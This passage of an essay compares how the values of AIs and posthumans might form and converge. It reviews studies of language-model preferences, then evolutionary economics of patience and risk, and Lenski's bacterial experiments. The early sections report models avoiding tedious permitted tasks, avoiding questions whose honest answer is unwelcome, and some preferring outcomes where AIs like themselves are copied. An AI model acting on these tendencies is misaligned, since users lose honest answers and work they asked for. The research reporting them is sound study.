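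A consistent ranking might still have no influence on what a model does. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Language-model judges, who were not told what was at stake, picked the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

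The models could write better, since simply urging them to do well produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. Harmful causes did make their work worse. When winning would fund something that developers had probably trained models to avoid, the work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no particular cause. Zhou and Ackerman therefore found that some values affected what the models wrote, but they did not find the finely graded preferences that the choice experiments revealed.

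Evidence is stronger when models have to act on their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models pick a task and then start doing it. Given a shorter and a longer version, models chose the shorter one more often for dull work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty predict its later actions much better than its stated preferences do.

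### Why models resemble one another

Models from different companies share many preferences and stated values. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities were more similar the more capable the models were. When Wang and colleagues ranked ten types of question by how much each model liked answering them, the median correlation between two models was about 0.79. Explaining concepts ranked high for every model, and making ethical judgments ranked low. For tasks from real occupations, the correlations were only about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed at all. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Huang and others, which found that models agreed almost perfectly on the values they stated, far more than people do, but often behaved inconsistently with those values.

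Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models have similar values because they were trained on overlapping text. That would make the similarity closer to common descent than to convergence, since the models are not separate lineages but all derive from a large body of human writing. To learn whether minds of independent origin converge, researchers would need models trained on no shared text and nothing written by humans, and nobody has built such a model that can answer a questionnaire.

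Later training can make related models diverge. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. The training moved Alibaba's Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, but it moved early versions of Meta's Llama in a quite different direction. Training on human preferences evidently doesn't guarantee that a model becomes more like humans.

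### Acquired preferences and inherent values

Heylighen would call all the preferences in these studies acquired, meaning that a model takes them from its designers, its users and human text. He reserves the term "inherent values" for those that come from a living thing's need to keep itself going. A model does nothing to keep itself going, and if the power fails in a data centre, the staff deal with it. He thinks this difference is why biological values persist and keep their force when nobody is asking about them, while an AI's do not.

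The measurements support part of this. Some models in Mazeika and colleagues' study leaned towards outcomes in which AIs like themselves were copied, which resembles a biological drive. But the models were answering hypothetical questions, and Zhou and Ackerman's result gives little reason to think such answers affect what a model does. The avoidance of unwelcome truths also seems to fit what Heylighen would expect from a product selected to please.

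The dislike of tedium fits less well. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, so neither usefulness nor the training objective explains why models avoid them. They also asked models to write whatever they liked, then devised questions that would call for similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every type that people had actually asked. The simplest explanation may be that models learned the dislike from the many things people have written about how boring paperwork is, though nobody has tested this. If so, the preference is acquired in Heylighen's sense but is still inconvenient for users.

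His distinction is therefore more about where a preference came from than how strong it is. If only self-maintaining systems can have inherent values, language models lack them by definition. That doesn't mean their acquired preferences will stay weak or harmless, since some people have died for their belief in democracy, which is also acquired.

### Raising an AI like a child

Parents and teachers instil values much as developers do, by example, praise and disapproval. Children learn social norms such as queuing this way and are not born with them. People who expect AIs to turn out reasonably human argue that if imitation and social pressure work on children, they should also work on a machine that has read far more than any child and has had its behaviour corrected far more often.

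The standard reply is that child-rearing works because a child's brain grows in a particular way and finds some things rewarding before any lesson starts. Praise works on a toddler because she already wants to please her parents, and "How would you like it if he did that to you?" works because she knows what being hit feels like. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and obey simple commands but never learned to speak, while the human child began copying her food bark.

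This reply is right about children, but the chimpanzee also shows why it is limited as an argument about AI. Gua failed at the imitation itself, whereas language models are very good at it despite having nothing much like a human brain. A machine can evidently learn some of what a child learns by another route, but it is unclear whether it acquires the motive as well as the behaviour. A child who has learned to share because she minds when others cry will probably share in situations her parents never thought of. A model that has learned what sharing looks like may do the same, or it may share only in situations similar to the examples it learned from.

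The biology that makes children teachable also gives them impulses, such as hitting their brothers, that good example never fully removes. An AI lacks these impulses, so its trainers have less to overcome, but they also have less to fall back on if the training goes wrong. The closest AI equivalent to the genetic safety net that Grace described is human writing, which developers return to whenever they train a new model from scratch. However, the text available for training now includes a growing amount written by models, and an AI that trained its successors entirely on its own output would not return to human writing at all.

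## The argument that competition settles what successors want

If AI systems train their successors without going back to human writing, each generation's values will depend on what the previous one passed on and on which systems were copied most. Hanson thinks the second factor matters more in the end, for both AIs and posthumans. He has argued this since the 1990s, though he has changed his mind about what competition will produce.

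In his 1997 mailing-list post, Hanson drew on economists' work to predict a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". Bayesians use the rules of probability to revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. Hanson did not mention whether these creatures would want descendants.

That wish appeared two years later, when Hanson (1999), in *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, considered minds that can edit their own motives. Such minds would replace what they want with what they want to want, and later do it again. Because most people are vague about what they want to want, values would at first become more varied, and Hanson expected this variety to speed up selection. Minds that change their values at random would drop out, and values that lead to more reproduction would then spread, faster still if minds could copy themselves. He expected many kinds of creature to remain, wanting different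 things, and thought it a safe bet that they would include smart creatures that "just directly want to be selected for".

Robin Hanson's 2008 Overcoming Bias post *Evolved Desires* argues that, unless a singleton takes over, selection lets us forecast what future creatures will want, and it works out their attitudes to time and risk. *On Evolved Values* (2021) argues that creatures with a simple, abstract aim will be the general rule. This is a much bolder claim than he made in 1999, when he treated such creatures as one likely outcome among many. It relies on the idea that a simple, abstract aim works better in diverse and changing environments than a mess of habits does.

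The 2021 argument works only if competition continues and the usual conditions for selection hold, meaning that agents inherit different values and some values lead to more reproduction than others. An agent that explicitly wants descendants must also do better, across many environments, than one with a bundle of drives that used to produce them.

Hanson thinks this argument applies to almost any society. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection favours people who please mobs. If a world government rations reproduction, selection favours people who win its approval. He also warns against a common mistake about cultural selection, which is to treat a temporary gain as a lasting one. Your efforts may make the colour purple more popular, but if the habits behind those efforts spread less than their rivals, there will be fewer and fewer people like you to promote purple, and in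 time it will decline too. He applies the same reasoning to someone who builds a bridge for everybody at the expense of her own lineage, since there will be fewer bridge-builders later.

### Heredity and success

Suppose a value helps its holders make 5 per cent more copies of themselves per generation than their rivals, but one copy in ten loses the value through accident or editing. The number of holders then shrinks by 5.5 per cent per generation relative to the rivals (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945), so the value dies out even though it helps them reproduce.

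Software could do much better than this, since a computer can copy a file exactly. But as long as developers keep training new models, competition selects among training methods and companies, and a model's values spread only if the company keeps them in later models.

A reader's comment under the 2021 Overcoming Bias post questions the link between values and reproduction. If half of a population is obsessed with having descendants but hopeless at it, while the other half cares only moderately but is very competent, the competent half takes over and the average wish for descendants falls. This is right, but only until everyone is competent. Those who care a little more about descendants will then start to gain on the rest. The objection would hold permanently only if caring more made people less competent.

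Another reader raised the harder case of minds made by somebody else, which wouldn't need to value reproduction at all. Every Bramley apple tree comes, by grafting, from one tree that grew in a Nottinghamshire garden about two hundred years ago. Gardeners keep copying it because its apples make good pies, although the tree has never wanted anything. An AI that companies copy because customers like it is similar. Hanson would say that it has learned to please customers as a strategy for getting copied. But as long as customers do the choosing, an AI that simply enjoys pleasing them would get copied just as often, so selection wouldn't favor either motive.

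### Would wanting descendants beat having good habits?

Evolution has gone on for a very long time without producing an animal that wants descendants above all else. People want food, sex, status and the company of their children. Men who wanted descendants above all else would pay to donate sperm, but many sperm banks pay their donors.

The economics paper *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) models natural selection as an employer and the individual as an employee, each with information the other lacks. Over a long evolutionary history, animals that ate well left more offspring. An individual animal has no record of that history, but it can see where the food is. According to the abstract, an inborn desire for food combines the two kinds of information, so the animal can make the best choice without knowing what food is for. One implication is that people will sometimes sacrifice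 offspring for other things they like.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) report a second explanation, from the economist Arthur Robson, in *Information, evolution and utility*. If a woman cared only about descendants, she would have to learn what to eat from how many of her children survived. That would give her only a handful of data points, most of them too late to be useful. A taste for certain nutrients gives her feedback at every meal.

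Better minds would remove much of the first difficulty. Anyone who has read a book on nutrition knows what food is for without relying on an inborn craving. This seems to be the best argument for Hanson's view, because cravings can become harmful when circumstances change. In a world full of supermarkets, loving sugar for its own sake leads people to eat too much of it, whereas someone who wanted it only as a means to healthy grandchildren would cut down.

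Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, gives this idea some mathematical support. He uses a bandit problem, in which an individual faces the equivalent of a row of slot machines with unknown odds and must learn which to play. If its utility (the score it tries to raise) comes from the rate at which it produces expected offspring, a simple rule of thumb lets it adapt quickly whatever the odds. Robson also proves a converse: any rule that does best under all possible odds must contain this utility function implicitly, in the sense that an observer could infer it from the choices. This result is weaker than Hanson needs, because a creature can choose as if it wanted offspring without thinking about them. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios overlook other evolutionary work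 and oversimplify behaviour. Vromen's alternatives include specialised mental modules and quick rules of thumb.

Better minds will still have too little feedback. Someone choosing between two plans for settling a galaxy can't try each a thousand times and count the descendants. She will need intermediate goals, such as energy, allies and working spacecraft. A rival who loves spacecraft for their own sake will do equally well until spacecraft stop being useful. The advantage of explicitly wanting descendants therefore depends on how often the world changes so that such goals no longer help reproduction.

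Hanson's comparison also leaves out other explicit aims. He compares the aim of having descendants only with a bundle of habits. A lineage that wants as many libraries as possible to exist a million years from now can plan just as flexibly as one that wants descendants, and it will also give up habits that get in the way, such as eating too much sugar. It falls behind only to the extent that it builds libraries before then.

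### How much successors would care about the future

Hanson's predictions about time and risk are easier to test, because economists have worked them out in detail. Discounting the future means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives.

In the 2008 post, Hanson derives a discount rate from sexual reproduction. A mother will be too old to have more children in a generation's time, so anything she saves until then can only help relatives such as her daughter, who shares half her genes. A gene for saving spreads only if the daughter gets at least two units for each unit the mother gives up. One unit is enough for an asexual creature, because its offspring carry all its genes.

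This result comes from Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*. (Hanson credited it to Hansson and Stuart in 1997, apparently by mistake, since Rogers names sexual reproduction as something his model adds to theirs.) Rogers considers a benefit that reaches the daughter when she is as old as her mother is now. Both then have the same prospects of further children, so only their relatedness and the growth of the population matter. If a generation lasts T years, the population grows at rate ρ and the interest rate is i, the gene breaks even when

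2e^(ρT) = e^(iT), which gives i = (ln 2)/T + ρ.

With 30-year generations and no population growth, the rate is 0.693/30, or about 2.3 per cent a year. Rogers used a generation length of 28.9 years, from Taiwan in 1906, and got 2.4 per cent. He thought this agreed reasonably well with real long-term interest rates.

The agreement turned out to be weak evidence for Rogers's argument. In a comment on the paper, Robson and Szentes (2008) pointed out that a 20-year-old mother could also save for her newborn daughter to use at 20, and a 30-year-old for her newborn to use at 30. By Rogers's reasoning, the first requires an interest rate of about 3.5 per cent and the second 2.3 per cent. Both rates can't hold at once, so most of these transfers won't happen and the formula doesn't apply to them. They also showed that Rogers's measure of the value of offspring works only if all offspring are alike,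 which they aren't if some receive larger gifts. They kept his basic idea that preferences can be derived from reproductive value, but concluded that his 2 per cent doesn't follow.

The contrast between sexual and asexual creatures also failed. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, start with an asexual creature that can spend food on offspring this year or next. It survives to next year with probability p, and the population grows by a factor λ each year. For the type that grows fastest, an offspring next year counts for p/λ of an offspring now. With 98 per cent survival and 3 per cent growth, that is about 0.95. So asexual creatures discount future offspring too, at the rate of mortality plus population growth. Growth matters because an offspring born today can have offspring of its own by next year.

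They then add sexual reproduction to the model. Each parent now values every child half as much, but this applies to next year's children as well as this year's, so the half cancels out when a parent compares the two years. Sexual reproduction also makes parents keep more for themselves and give less to their young. Parents who keep more are likelier to be alive next year, which gives them more reason to wait, so sexual reproduction can make adults more patient. The model allows gifts only to newborns and makes several other simplifications, so this result isn't a general law. But it is enough to show that sexual reproduction does not always lead to Hanson's rule of a half per generation.

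How a lineage reproduces is part of its origin, so a permanent effect of reproduction on patience would be a problem for Hanson's argument. In 1997 he answered that selection would also change how lineages reproduce. He thought that once minds can exchange information without sex, the longer horizons of asexual reproduction should win. Robson and colleagues support his conclusion for a different reason. In their model, a sexual population grows more slowly, all else equal, because each parent gives too little to the children when half the benefit goes to the other parent's genes.

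Sex has persisted in nature for over a billion years, so all else isn't equal there. The usual explanations are that sex combines good mutations and helps animals keep ahead of parasites. Software minds could perhaps get the same benefits by copying useful parts from one another. From the start, emulations and AIs would reproduce by copying, but posthumans with ordinary bodies would have to give up sexual reproduction, and many might refuse even if they fell behind competitors.

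Circumstances may affect the discount rate more than the mode of reproduction does. If a population of AIs doubled every year, the asexual formula would give a discount rate of about 69 per cent a year, roughly thirty times the rate Rogers found for humans. If the same AIs later filled all the available space and hardly ever lost a copy, the rate would fall almost to zero. Hanson's very patient creatures belong to this later period.

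Disasters also affect patience. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that when a whole population shares the same risk of death, selection favours a discount rate above the sum of the mortality and population growth rates. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, explains this with a population that doubles every year unless disaster strikes. Delayed offspring are useful only if there is no disaster, but then the population has doubled, so each one is a smaller share of it.

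The environment can even change how much people like to work. Hansson and Stuart (1990) found in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* that selected agents act as if they counted every generation's welfare equally, but that their work, saving and consumption vary with their surroundings. Collins writes in *Natural selection and saving* that their model suggests harsh environments favour a stronger preference for saving. A lineage that settled somewhere barren could therefore come to differ from others with the same ancestor and resemble lineages with different ancestors that settled there too.

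### Gambling with offspring

Hanson expects evolved creatures to fear shared risks more than individual ones. He writes that they can be "terrified of global catastrophe, mildly concerned about car accidents". Losing one member makes little difference to a large lineage, but a disaster that hits every member at once could end it.

The computer engineer Wei Dai gave this example in the comments on *Evolved Desires*. A creature that plays safe leaves 100 offspring, while one that gambles has an even chance of leaving 1 or 1,000. If the gambles are independent, about half of a large lineage of gamblers wins in each generation. The lineage then multiplies by about 500.5 per generation, the arithmetic mean of the two outcomes, and easily overtakes the cautious one.

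If a single coin toss each generation decides the outcome for all the gamblers, their lineage multiplies by 1 in a bad generation and by 1,000 in a good one. Its long-run growth factor per generation is the geometric mean, √(1 × 1,000), or about 32. Over one bad and one good generation, it grows a thousandfold, while the cautious lineage grows ten-thousandfold. The following figures assume that each lineage starts with one member and never runs out of room.

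| Generations | Cautious lineage | Gamblers, typical size | Gamblers, average size | Chance that gamblers are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁷ | 17% |
| 30 | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | about 10⁸¹ | 2% |

A few very lucky runs make the average enormous, but such runs become rarer over time. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, derive the general rule. If x is the number of offspring, the long-run growth rate is ln E[x] when risks are independent and E[ln x] when everyone shares them. Selection therefore favours creatures that maximise expected offspring in the first case and the expected logarithm of offspring in the second.

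Carl Shulman, who has written widely about the long-term future, argued against a logarithmic preference. Hanson's post quotes his argument that the resources within reach are finite, so a lineage should maximise its expected share of them and be indifferent between a 1 per cent chance of taking everything and a guaranteed 1 per cent. He said the proofs that favour caution assume infinitely many gambles, over which a lineage that keeps risking extinction is sure to die out.

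Hanson replied that a lineage faces a great many gambles before the end, even if the number is finite. Its final success is the product of its growth in each period. He claimed that for most attitudes to risk in the final result, the attitude to risk in each period approaches that of logarithmic utility as the number of periods grows.

Dai's example shows that this mathematical claim is wrong. Someone who wants the largest expected population after 3,000 rounds should gamble in every round, because when rounds are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. This holds for any number of rounds, and the calculation involves no logarithm.

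But that person's lineage would almost certainly lose. To keep up with the cautious lineage, it must win 2,000 of 3,000 tosses, when the expected number is 1,500 and the standard deviation is about 27. Dai accepted the economist Hans-Werner Sinn's result that the type with the highest expected logarithm almost certainly comes to dominate. So Hanson was right about which creatures selection would favour in a long series of shared gambles, though he gave a bad reason for it.

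That doesn't help with Shulman's battle for the solar system if it happens once and settles everything. Hanson says there would have been no earlier final battles to select for a special attitude to them, so creatures would probably extend the caution they had learned from ordinary battles. He may be right, but this is a guess about how minds generalise. If they generalise differently, selection can't correct them afterwards, and if several lineages gamble on taking everything, one of them will win.

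Dai also doubted that selection produces preferences in the sense Hanson meant. If creatures should maximise offspring when risks are independent and the logarithm of offspring when everyone shares them, their utility function would have to change from one decision to the next. He thought it made more sense to say that evolution selects strategies, and suggested that this may be why people have no direct preference about how many descendants they have. Hanson answered that one can split any risk into a shared and an independent part and treat each accordingly.

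A single preference could cover both cases. Suppose a creature cares about the logarithm of its whole lineage's size. One member's private gamble hardly changes that total, and a logarithm is nearly linear over small changes, so the creature will be almost neutral about the risk. A gamble that the whole lineage takes together changes the total a lot, so the creature will be cautious. This counts in favour of Hanson's explicit aims, since a creature with this one preference can work out how to treat a kind of risk it has never met, provided it knows who else is taking the gamble.

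Copied minds will have more risks in common than people do. A thousand copies of one AI investor may all buy the same worthless shares at the same time, whereas a thousand human investors will make different mistakes. If selection acts on lineages of copies, it should favour either more caution or some deliberate variety among them.

How cautious selected creatures look also depends on which safe alternative a gamble is compared with. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes model populations that grow continuously. According to Robson and Samuelson, the model implies that selection is neutral even about shared risks to the growth rate, but this doesn't contradict the case for caution. A lineage with an even chance each year of quadrupling or staying the same size does worse than one that grows by the average factor of 2.5 every year. It does exactly as well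 as one that doubles every year, which matches its average growth rate.

The attitudes to risk that selection favours may also depend on age. Robson and Samuelson find conditions under which shared risks to fertility speed up population growth when they fall on the young and slow it down when they fall on the old. Selection would then favour people who seek shared risks to their income in youth and avoid them later. Hanson suggested in 1997 that we should also expect young men to be overoptimistic, because believing in their own prospects helps them convince young women. Neither prediction applies to a mind that has no youth and no mates to attract.

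### Investors instead of parents

Hanson's 1997 prediction of risk-averse successors came from a 1992 paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley about competition for wealth. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000) summarises their finding that if everyone follows the same savings rule, investors who maximise the expected logarithm of their returns end up with all the wealth. If nobody invests that way, the winners needn't be the people with the most accurate beliefs.

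Sandroni got a different result by letting investors choose how much to save. Among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately prosper, and those who don't are driven out of the market. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that in complete markets, where people can buy insurance against every possible event, patience and beliefs alone determine who survives, regardless of attitude to risk.

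The reason is that everyone faces the same prices. Each investor buys claims on a future event until the extra satisfaction from one more claim, weighted by how likely she thinks the event is and how much she discounts it, is in line with the price. Suppose two investors are equally patient and hold the same beliefs, but one dislikes risk much more. She pays the other to bear more of it, so her income is smoother than his, but neither is ever driven out of the market.

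Suppose they differ slightly in patience, so that one values next year at 99 per cent of this year and the other at 98 per cent. If both have logarithmic preferences, the ratio of the less patient one's consumption to the other's falls to about 36 per cent of its starting level after a century. After a thousand years it has fallen by a factor of more than 25,000.

These results don't contradict the offspring gamble. Dai's creatures couldn't insure themselves, so a bad toss directly reduced their numbers. With complete insurance, a lineage's aversion to risk doesn't affect its survival. Real markets are somewhere in between. Blume and Easley find that when markets are incomplete, preferences about payoffs can affect survival, and markets may no longer favour people with accurate beliefs. Whether selection makes successors cautious therefore depends partly on how well they can insure themselves.

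The case that competition favours accurate beliefs is somewhat stronger, but it depends on what investors believed at the start. Blume and Easley find that, other things equal, the market favours Bayesians who started out treating the truth as possible. An investor who never considered the right theory can't learn it, however much evidence arrives. Among those who did consider it, survival also depends on how large a range of theories they started with.

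### Which preferences competition settles

Most of these models start from the assumption that agents differ in patience, caution or information, and show which of them will gain. They deal much less with what the agents want their resources for. In Blume and Easley's model of complete markets, an investor who spends her income on opera survives just as well as one who spends it on her nephews, provided they are equally patient and well informed.

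Winning also means different things in different models. In Rogers's model and the offspring gamble, the winners are the most numerous, but in market models they are the richest. One of Hanson's readers suggested that most future agents might be small ones that care about replicating, while most territory might belong to agents that care about holding it. Owning a solar system may give more influence over the future than having a trillion copies, and a lineage could dominate without wanting descendants at all.

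Under continued competition, posthumans and AIs should become alike in how they handle resources. They should save when saving benefits them, hold fairly accurate beliefs about whatever affects their growth, and avoid uninsurable risks that could ruin the whole lineage. These habits follow from their circumstances, so ancestry makes little difference except where it has left them with different bodies, life cycles or ways of reproducing.

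Competition limits successors' final goals much less than it limits their behavior. A posthuman family that saves for its grandchildren and an AI that saves to prove theorems could hold the same investments. They fall behind competitors only when the AI spends its savings on proving theorems, or the family spends its savings on making its grandchildren happy rather than on having more of them.

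## How fast a difference in origin fades under selection

Two lineages under the same competitive pressure might take anywhere from ten generations to ten million to become alike. Economists' models of selection mostly predict who wins in the end, not how long it takes. Biologists have had to study the timing, because many of the species they compare are still adapting. They have a standard model of the process, and since 1988 they have also observed it in flasks of bacteria.

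### A trait on a spring

The model is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which the biologist Thomas Hansen brought into the comparison of species in 1997. It follows one measurable trait in one lineage. *TreeExp2* likens the process to a random walk with an elastic spring attached. Butler and King (2004), in *Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*, write the change in the trait over a very short time as

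dX = α(θ − X)dt + σdB

X is the lineage's average value for the trait, θ is the optimum towards which selection pulls it, and α is the strength of the pull. dt is a short interval of time, and dB is a random change, equally likely to be up or down, which is scaled by σ. Because the pull is proportional to the distance from the optimum, a lineage that starts far away moves quickly at first and slows as it gets close.

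If the trait starts at X₀, its expected value after time t is θ + (X₀ − θ)e^(−αt). The expected distance from the optimum halves every ln 2/α units of time, a period called the half-life. *A Cautionary Note on “A Cautionary Note …”* (Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues, 2023) describes the half-life as the average time a trait takes to get halfway from its ancestral state to a new optimum.

Suppose two lineages start 10 units apart, on an arbitrary scale, in how much they care about strangers, and the half-life is 100 generations. If they have the same optimum, the gap halves five times in 500 generations and falls to 10/32, or about 0.31. If the lineage that starts higher also has an optimum 4 units higher, only the other 6 units fade, and the gap settles near 4. With no pull toward an optimum (α = 0), the expected gap stays at 10.

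| Generations | Expected gap, same optimum | Expected gap, optima 4 apart | Expected gap, no pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 500 | 0.31 | 4.19 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.01 | 10 |

The lasting gap of 4 would appear even if the lineages had started out identical. Grabowski and colleagues mention that Hansen's first example was the teeth of horses, some of which graze while others browse on leaves. Grass wears teeth down, so grazers do better with tall ones, whatever their ancestry. Similarly, an AI that can restore itself from a backup may always have a lower optimum for fear of death than a posthuman with one body, and that difference would come from how the two live now.

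The figures in the table are averages over many possible histories, and any single history also includes the random nudges. If σ is 0.1 units per generation, two lineages with the same optimum will typically end up about 1.2 units apart by chance alone. The inherited gap shrinks below that after roughly 300 generations. After that, it would be hard to tell from measurements of both lineages which had started higher.

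With no selective pull, random changes accumulate. After 5,000 generations, these changes alone typically produce a gap of about 10 units, as large as the inherited one. So ancestry can explain less and less of the distance between the lineages even if they don't converge.

The half-life in this example is measured in generations, and posthumans and AIs are unlikely to have generations of the same length. Suppose both have an optimum of 20, posthumans start at 10 and AIs start at 0. If posthumans have a new generation every 30 years and AIs have one every year, a half-life of 100 generations is 3,000 years for posthumans and 100 years for AIs. The AIs catch up after about 103 years, when both lineages are at 10.2. Someone who compared them only then would conclude that they had converged. But after 500 years the AIs are at 19.4 and the posthumans are at 11.1. The AIs are now ahead by more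 than 8 units, and this gap takes thousands of years to close.

### Half-lives in real animals

Measured half-lives in animals tend to be very long. *Selective regimes and functional anatomy in the mustelid forelimb* fits the model to the front legs of weasels, otters, badgers and their relatives, and gives a half-life of 2.65 million years for the main pattern of variation among species and 6.25 million for the next. *Diversity and evolution of cerebellar folding in mammals* gives an average half-life of 20 million years for the size and folding of mammals' brains. At that rate, a difference takes about 86 million years to shrink by 95 per cent.

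Selection itself can act faster than the long half-life suggests. Butler and King describe two ways of reading the equation. Russell Lande showed in 1976 that it can describe a population evolving towards a nearby optimum, which may not take long. Hansen thought that evolution across whole groups of species was far too slow for that. On his reading, a trait is a compromise among many conflicting demands. A badger's leg, for example, has to work for both digging and walking, and it has to fit the rest of the body. The long half-life measures how slowly that compromise shifts.

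Values may be compromises too. Selection could remove generosity quickly if generosity were a separate part of the mind. But if the same disposition also makes people good parents and reliable business partners, a lineage can't lose it without losing those qualities, and it may fade much more slowly than its disadvantages alone would suggest.

Biologists also disagree about how far to trust the model. *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models* says it is misleading to describe the model as one of stabilising selection, which holds a trait near its present value. According to Grabowski and colleagues, it also warns that standard tests too often detect a pull in data produced by pure drift.

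Grabowski and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,200 simulated traits that had no pull. Depending on the number of species and the shape of the family tree, the test wrongly found a pull in between 2 and 16 per cent of runs, with the worst result for a tree of only 25 species. But the estimated half-lives were mostly longer than the history of the group, which in practice means hardly any pull. Researchers who looked at the half-life and its margin of error would have been clearly wrong in at most 4 per cent of runs for any kind of tree. Grabowski and colleagues' defence of the model seems right, but it depends on researchers checking the half-life, not just the test result.

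### Twelve populations and one sugar

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, each from a single cell of the same strain. Every day his laboratory moved a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria grew back a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, then ran out of glucose and starved until the next day. The laboratory also froze samples that it could later revive, which let it make ancestors compete with their descendants. A population's fitness is its growth rate in such a contest divided by the ancestor's.

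*Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification* (Lenski and Travisano 1995) covers the first 10,000 generations. Average fitness rose by 0.48, so the bacteria ended up growing about 50% faster than their ancestor. All twelve populations followed similar but not identical curves, and the standard deviation of fitness among them was 0.05, about a tenth of the average gain. This variation appeared early and persisted, even though improvement slowed from 0.108 per thousand generations near the start to 0.008 in the second half.

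The populations began identical, so they can't have inherited the differences. Lenski and Travisano estimate that every possible single-letter change in the DNA occurred more than a hundred times, on average, in each population, so the populations didn't lack mutations either. But the mutations occurred in a different order in each population. A mutation that helps straight away can take over a population and make later improvements harder.

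In the fitted curves, the fitter populations were also gaining fitness faster at generation 10,000 (a correlation of 0.85). If the populations had all been heading for one optimum, as in the simple fading model, those furthest behind should have been improving fastest. Lenski and Travisano concluded that the populations had probably approached different fitness peaks. A peak is a design that no small change can improve, even if a better design exists.

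Later measurements show that the populations hadn't reached a fitness peak by 10,000 generations. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that Wiser and colleagues followed fitness to 50,000 generations and found that a curve with no upper limit fitted much better than one that levels off. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that every population was still adapting after 61,500 generations. Small differences in fitness have nevertheless persisted, according to *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018).

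This is some evidence against Hanson's view that evolution will find the answer if selection is strong and the problem is simple enough to have a unique one. Few problems seem simpler than growing on one sugar in a flask, yet twelve initially identical populations solved it to different degrees. But the spread was small, at 10 per cent of the gain, so predicting the average outcome for all twelve would have been fairly accurate.

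Cell size varied more among the populations. All twelve evolved bigger cells, which surprised Lenski, who would have expected small cells to absorb scarce sugar more efficiently. The average increase was 0.44 femtolitres (a femtolitre is a trillionth of a millilitre). The standard deviation was 0.14 femtolitres, or about 30 per cent of the average increase. In the Harvard Gazette's *evolution in real time* (2014), Lenski says the bacteria adapted to glucose in "similar, though not identical, ways".

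### Moving diverged populations to a new sugar

In Lenski's experiment, populations that started out the same diverged. *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (Travisano, Mongold and colleagues, 1995) tested whether selection could make diverged populations similar again. According to Blount and colleagues, Travisano's team took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. They then grew all 36 for another 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar.

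The clones started with very different fitness on maltose, but the populations founded from them rapidly became similar. Travisano and colleagues found the same in a second experiment, where populations in identical environments reached similar fitness regardless of their history or chance events. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended more on history and chance. A later paper by Smith and others describes the initial differences in fitness as reduced but not erased.

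The clones' large initial differences are surprising because a maltose molecule is just two glucose molecules joined together, so a population that had become good at growing on glucose might be expected to grow well on maltose too. The LTEE's *Repeatability of Evolution*, a page on lessons from Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, puts the variation among populations on maltose at ten or more times their variation on glucose. Some populations later lost the ability to grow on maltose altogether, through mutations that also made them resistant to a virus none of them had ever been exposed to.

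Populations that looked nearly the same in the environment where they had been competing were therefore quite different when tested elsewhere. If minds behave the same way, a posthuman and an AI that have become indistinguishable as traders could still react very differently to their first war, or to the end of scarcity, because selection would not have acted on those reactions.

### The population that learned to eat citrate

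The liquid in the flasks has always contained citrate, an additional source of food that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Just before generation 31,500, one population began to use it. A few thousand generations later its numbers had grown several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had done so by generation 65,000, though all would have benefited.

One explanation was that the change needed an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. The other was that it depended on earlier mutations. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) tested these explanations by thawing frozen samples from different dates and letting them evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, and none among another 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later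 samples produced them, but very rarely. In the replays that Blount and colleagues summarise, the ability evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later.

So the outcome depended on the population's history. The decisive mutation copied a stretch of DNA, placing a silent gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Blount and colleagues also report later work showing that the ability to use citrate this way would have been slightly useful even to the ancestor. But early on, other mutations were improving growth on glucose so fast that weak citrate users would have lost to the cells that had them. The ability then became harmful for a while, and was slightly useful again only after further mutations. By then there was less competition from big improvements on glucose, so citrate users could survive long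 enough to get better at using citrate.

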